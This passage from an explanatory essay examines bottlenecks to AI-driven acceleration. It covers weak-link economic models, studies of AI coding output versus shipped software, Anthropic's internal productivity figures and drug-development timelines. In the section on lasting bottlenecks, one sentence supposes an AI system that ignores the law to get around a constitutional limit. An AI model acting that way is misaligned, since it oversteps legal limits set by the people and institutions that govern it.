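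The list overlaps with the limits Genewein and colleagues give, but adds human institutions and the distinction between the short and long run. Amodei expects these factors to limit a very capable system heavily at first and less over time, as the system finds ways around them.

He also expects further increases in intelligence to matter less and less, because the other factors will determine how fast progress goes. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is fair, but it is a better reason to be uncertain about the size of the gains than to expect large ones.

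### Specialised knowledge

Lee's objection to superintelligence, written in late 2023, is about the need for data. He thinks knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important tasks. A physics student might reach the limits of what physicists know after 20 textbooks, and another 180 wouldn't make her superhuman because they mostly repeat the first 20. To learn more, she would have to do experiments, as Thomas Edison did when he tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb.

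Lee adds that knowledge, unlike computing power, doesn't transfer between fields; knowing French literature, for example, doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Much valuable knowledge is in private databases and in the heads of people in a particular firm or trade. He therefore expects many AI systems with different strengths, owned by the organisations that have the relevant knowledge, and expects performance on many tasks to level off near the human level.

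In mathematics, AI systems have since proved theorems that were in no textbook, so reaching the edge of human knowledge didn't stop them. But a mathematician needs no new observations, which makes mathematics more like chess than like most of the work Lee has in mind.

Lee's point about private knowledge is harder to dismiss. A firm that uses an AI system can give it access to the firm's files, and if the developer could learn from the files of thousands of firms, its system might have more knowledge about business than any of them. But firms have good reason to forbid this kind of learning in their contracts, especially if they compete with each other. Lee's argument therefore seems more useful for predicting who will benefit from AI than for setting a limit on how well AI systems can perform.

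### Weak links in the economy

Economists have applied the bottleneck calculation to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential:

output = (sum of weight × task output^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even infinite output on some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose two tasks have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and output on the first rises 100-fold while output on the second stays the same. With σ at 0.5, total output rises 4.8-fold, as in the consultant example. With σ at 0.25, it rises only 1.7-fold. In the full model, firms can also move workers and machines to the tasks that limit total output.

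Jones and Tonetti then estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American businesses between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. This suggests that better machines help mainly when firms use them for more tasks. The estimate is uncertain, partly because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic".

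In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then. In both simulations, faster automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

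Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario, with growth of 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. He expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Both sides could accept the formula and still disagree about when machines will be able to do the last few tasks, and economic data from before AI are of little help in predicting that.

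### Uneven ability in a chain of tasks

Dominic Coey also uses a weak-link model to work out when a jagged AI system, one with very uneven abilities, becomes useful. In this model, output is the product of the quality of every task, so one badly done task ruins the whole output. The economist Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

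In *On Jaggedness* (2026), Coey supposes that a firm can give each task to a person or an AI system, whichever does it better. The numbers below are made up to show the effect.

| Who does the work | Research | Writing | Client meetings | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| AI system | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| The better of the two on each task | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

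The AI system alone is much worse than the person, but the two together are much better than either. If writing and meetings are so closely linked that one worker has to do both, the best arrangement scores only 0.63. Coey expects firms to respond by reorganising jobs into tasks that are easier to separate.

Now suppose that the AI system's score for meetings rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Its score for the whole job then rises from 0.29 to 0.78, and a firm that couldn't divide the work gets all of that gain at once. The firm that already divided the work well sees no change in its score, although it may save a salary. Two firms using the same AI system could therefore disagree about which new version mattered.

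The chain matters less when one success is enough. Coey gives the example of a scientist looking for a proof or a new material, who can ignore a thousand failures if she can easily check the candidates.

### Ways around a bottleneck

Once the consultant's research and writing take less than an hour, she has good reason to cut the time she spends in meetings. If a written questionnaire could replace half of them, the job would take 10.8 hours and be 9.3 times faster than at the start. People direct effort at bottlenecks like this one, and a capable AI system could help find the substitute.

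Another way around slow experiments is to run fewer of them. If Edison had tested one material a day, 1,600 materials would have taken over four years. A system that could predict the best 16 candidates would cut that to 16 days, and 16 laboratories working in parallel could test them all in one day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Lee a similar answer about nanotechnology. He said a smarter designer could choose structures that work even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. Lee replied that a good idea is only a small part of an invention and that the remaining work would need a lot of human help.

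Parallel copies of an AI work very well on jobs that divide into separate pieces. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that about 1,000 AI agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, in 30 hours and with little human help. At the same pace, one agent would have needed more than three years. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents had a proof to follow and could work on many parts at once.

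Running more copies of an AI system can't shorten a sequence in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Ten successive two-week experiments take 20 weeks however many laboratories are available, unless someone finds a way to do fewer experiments.

The bottlenecks that last longest are those where the waiting is part of the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives three examples: learning what a drug does over decades of use, holding an election before the constitution allows it, and turning a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. The election differs from the other two because its bottleneck is legal. Greater intelligence doesn't remove it, but a parliament can by changing the constitution, and an AI system that ignored the law wouldn't be held up by it in the same way. In his prediction, Amodei assumes a system that respects such limits.

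### From code to software that people use

Software is the best place to test these ideas because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

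The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
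| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Gains are smaller when the measure is closer to something people can use. Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which makes human effort a severe bottleneck.

They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Apps also compete for people's time, which better programming doesn't increase.

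Part of the decline in the table may come from the measures themselves. AI systems can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines needn't mean 17 times as much work. A release counts once whether it contains one new feature or ten. So the true loss between writing and shipping is probably smaller than the fall from 17.3 to 1.3, though these measurement problems wouldn't explain why people don't use new apps more.

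*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found an even smaller effect on output. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the functions in American developers' Python code, but that the developers' output of code rose by only 3.6%. If all those functions had been additional, output would have risen by about 41%. Most of them seem to have replaced code that people would otherwise have written, and the developers didn't use the time they saved to publish much more code.

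### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

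Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they first used AI with how output changed for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use AI raised it by only about 12%, and most of the gain came as developers used AI more.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect, because they treat the steep rise in early 2026 as a change over time unrelated to AI. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

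The developers don't appear to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The estimated gain was 44% in newer projects but 12% in those from before 2022, where the true gain might have been zero.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. An AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

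This is an example of substitution, and it got the code through. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, so it is too early to say whether the company got around the bottleneck or postponed the problems.

### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported a similar contrast between its code output and its productivity. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had made them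 about four times as productive, and the company thinks the true figure was lower.

But Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the company's internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development.

Amdahl's law can reconcile these numbers. If coding had taken up less than 57% of research time, making it eight times faster and changing nothing else would speed up research as a whole by less than a factor of two. A share below 57% is plausible, since researchers also wait for experiments to finish, compete for computing power and decide what to try next. The calculation is rough because some of the new code is work nobody would have done before. In one case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the responsible engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

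Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck there too. Choosing goals is another weak point, but when people set the goal, Claude can far outperform them. Asked to make a small training program run faster, Anthropic's best model in April 2026 sped it up 52-fold. The best model a year earlier achieved a threefold speed-up, and a skilled person working four to eight hours achieves fourfold.

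On 5 November METR published an outside assessment based on internal data and interviews. As ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports, it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, which was six weeks older and covered only the acceleration due to AI. More computing power and staff would also raise the pace. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic removed a lot from the published report, so outsiders can't easily check METR's figure.

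Bottlenecks and compounding interact most directly in AI research. If every generation of models made research 20% faster than the last, ten generations would make it about six times faster. But if experiments and human decisions take up half the time and nobody can shorten them, research can never become more than twice as fast.

### Drug development

In drug development, thinking is a smaller part of the work and the waits are longer. Amodei, who used to work in biology, says experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. The table uses an imaginary drug that takes ten years to develop.

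| Change | Thinking and computing | Laboratory and animal experiments | Human trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 4 days | 3 years | 6 years | 9.0 years |
| Better choices also halve the time for experiments | 4 days | 1.5 years | 6 years | 7.5 years |
| The drug also works so well that trials take a year | 4 days | 1.5 years | 1 year | 2.5 years |

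Better thinking could save far more than the year that faster thinking saves, if it leads to more informative experiments and more effective drugs.

The last step in the table depends on the fact that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raises the rate to 80%, about 40 in each group are enough. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But those vaccines were unusually easy to test quickly, because so many people were catching the disease that the effect showed up within months. Patients with a slow disease may take years to get better or worse, even if the drug is excellent.

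Researchers can also develop many drugs at once. This doesn't make any one of them arrive sooner, but more arrive each year. If one candidate in ten succeeds in trials, choosing candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten would triple the number of new drugs without requiring more volunteers. But running ten times as many trials of the same size would require ten times as many volunteers.

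Amodei guesses that AI could make biology's most important discoveries at least ten times as often and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doesn't expect 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He thinks intelligence is the scarce input, mainly because a small number of researchers make many of the big discoveries and some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

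This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Researchers who make one big discovery get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. And CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity now that we know it worked, because we forget the many odd features of bacteria that led nowhere. Amodei's estimate also assumes that AI systems will run laboratories and design experiments, as well as analyse data.

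Ageing may be the hardest case. A trial of whether a drug extends people's lives could take decades. Amodei hopes for a biological marker, such as a blood test, that would show within months whether a drug is slowing ageing. An AI system might find a promising marker in existing medical records. But a drug could improve the marker without extending anyone's life, and researchers would still have to wait and see how long people live to rule that out for a new kind of drug.
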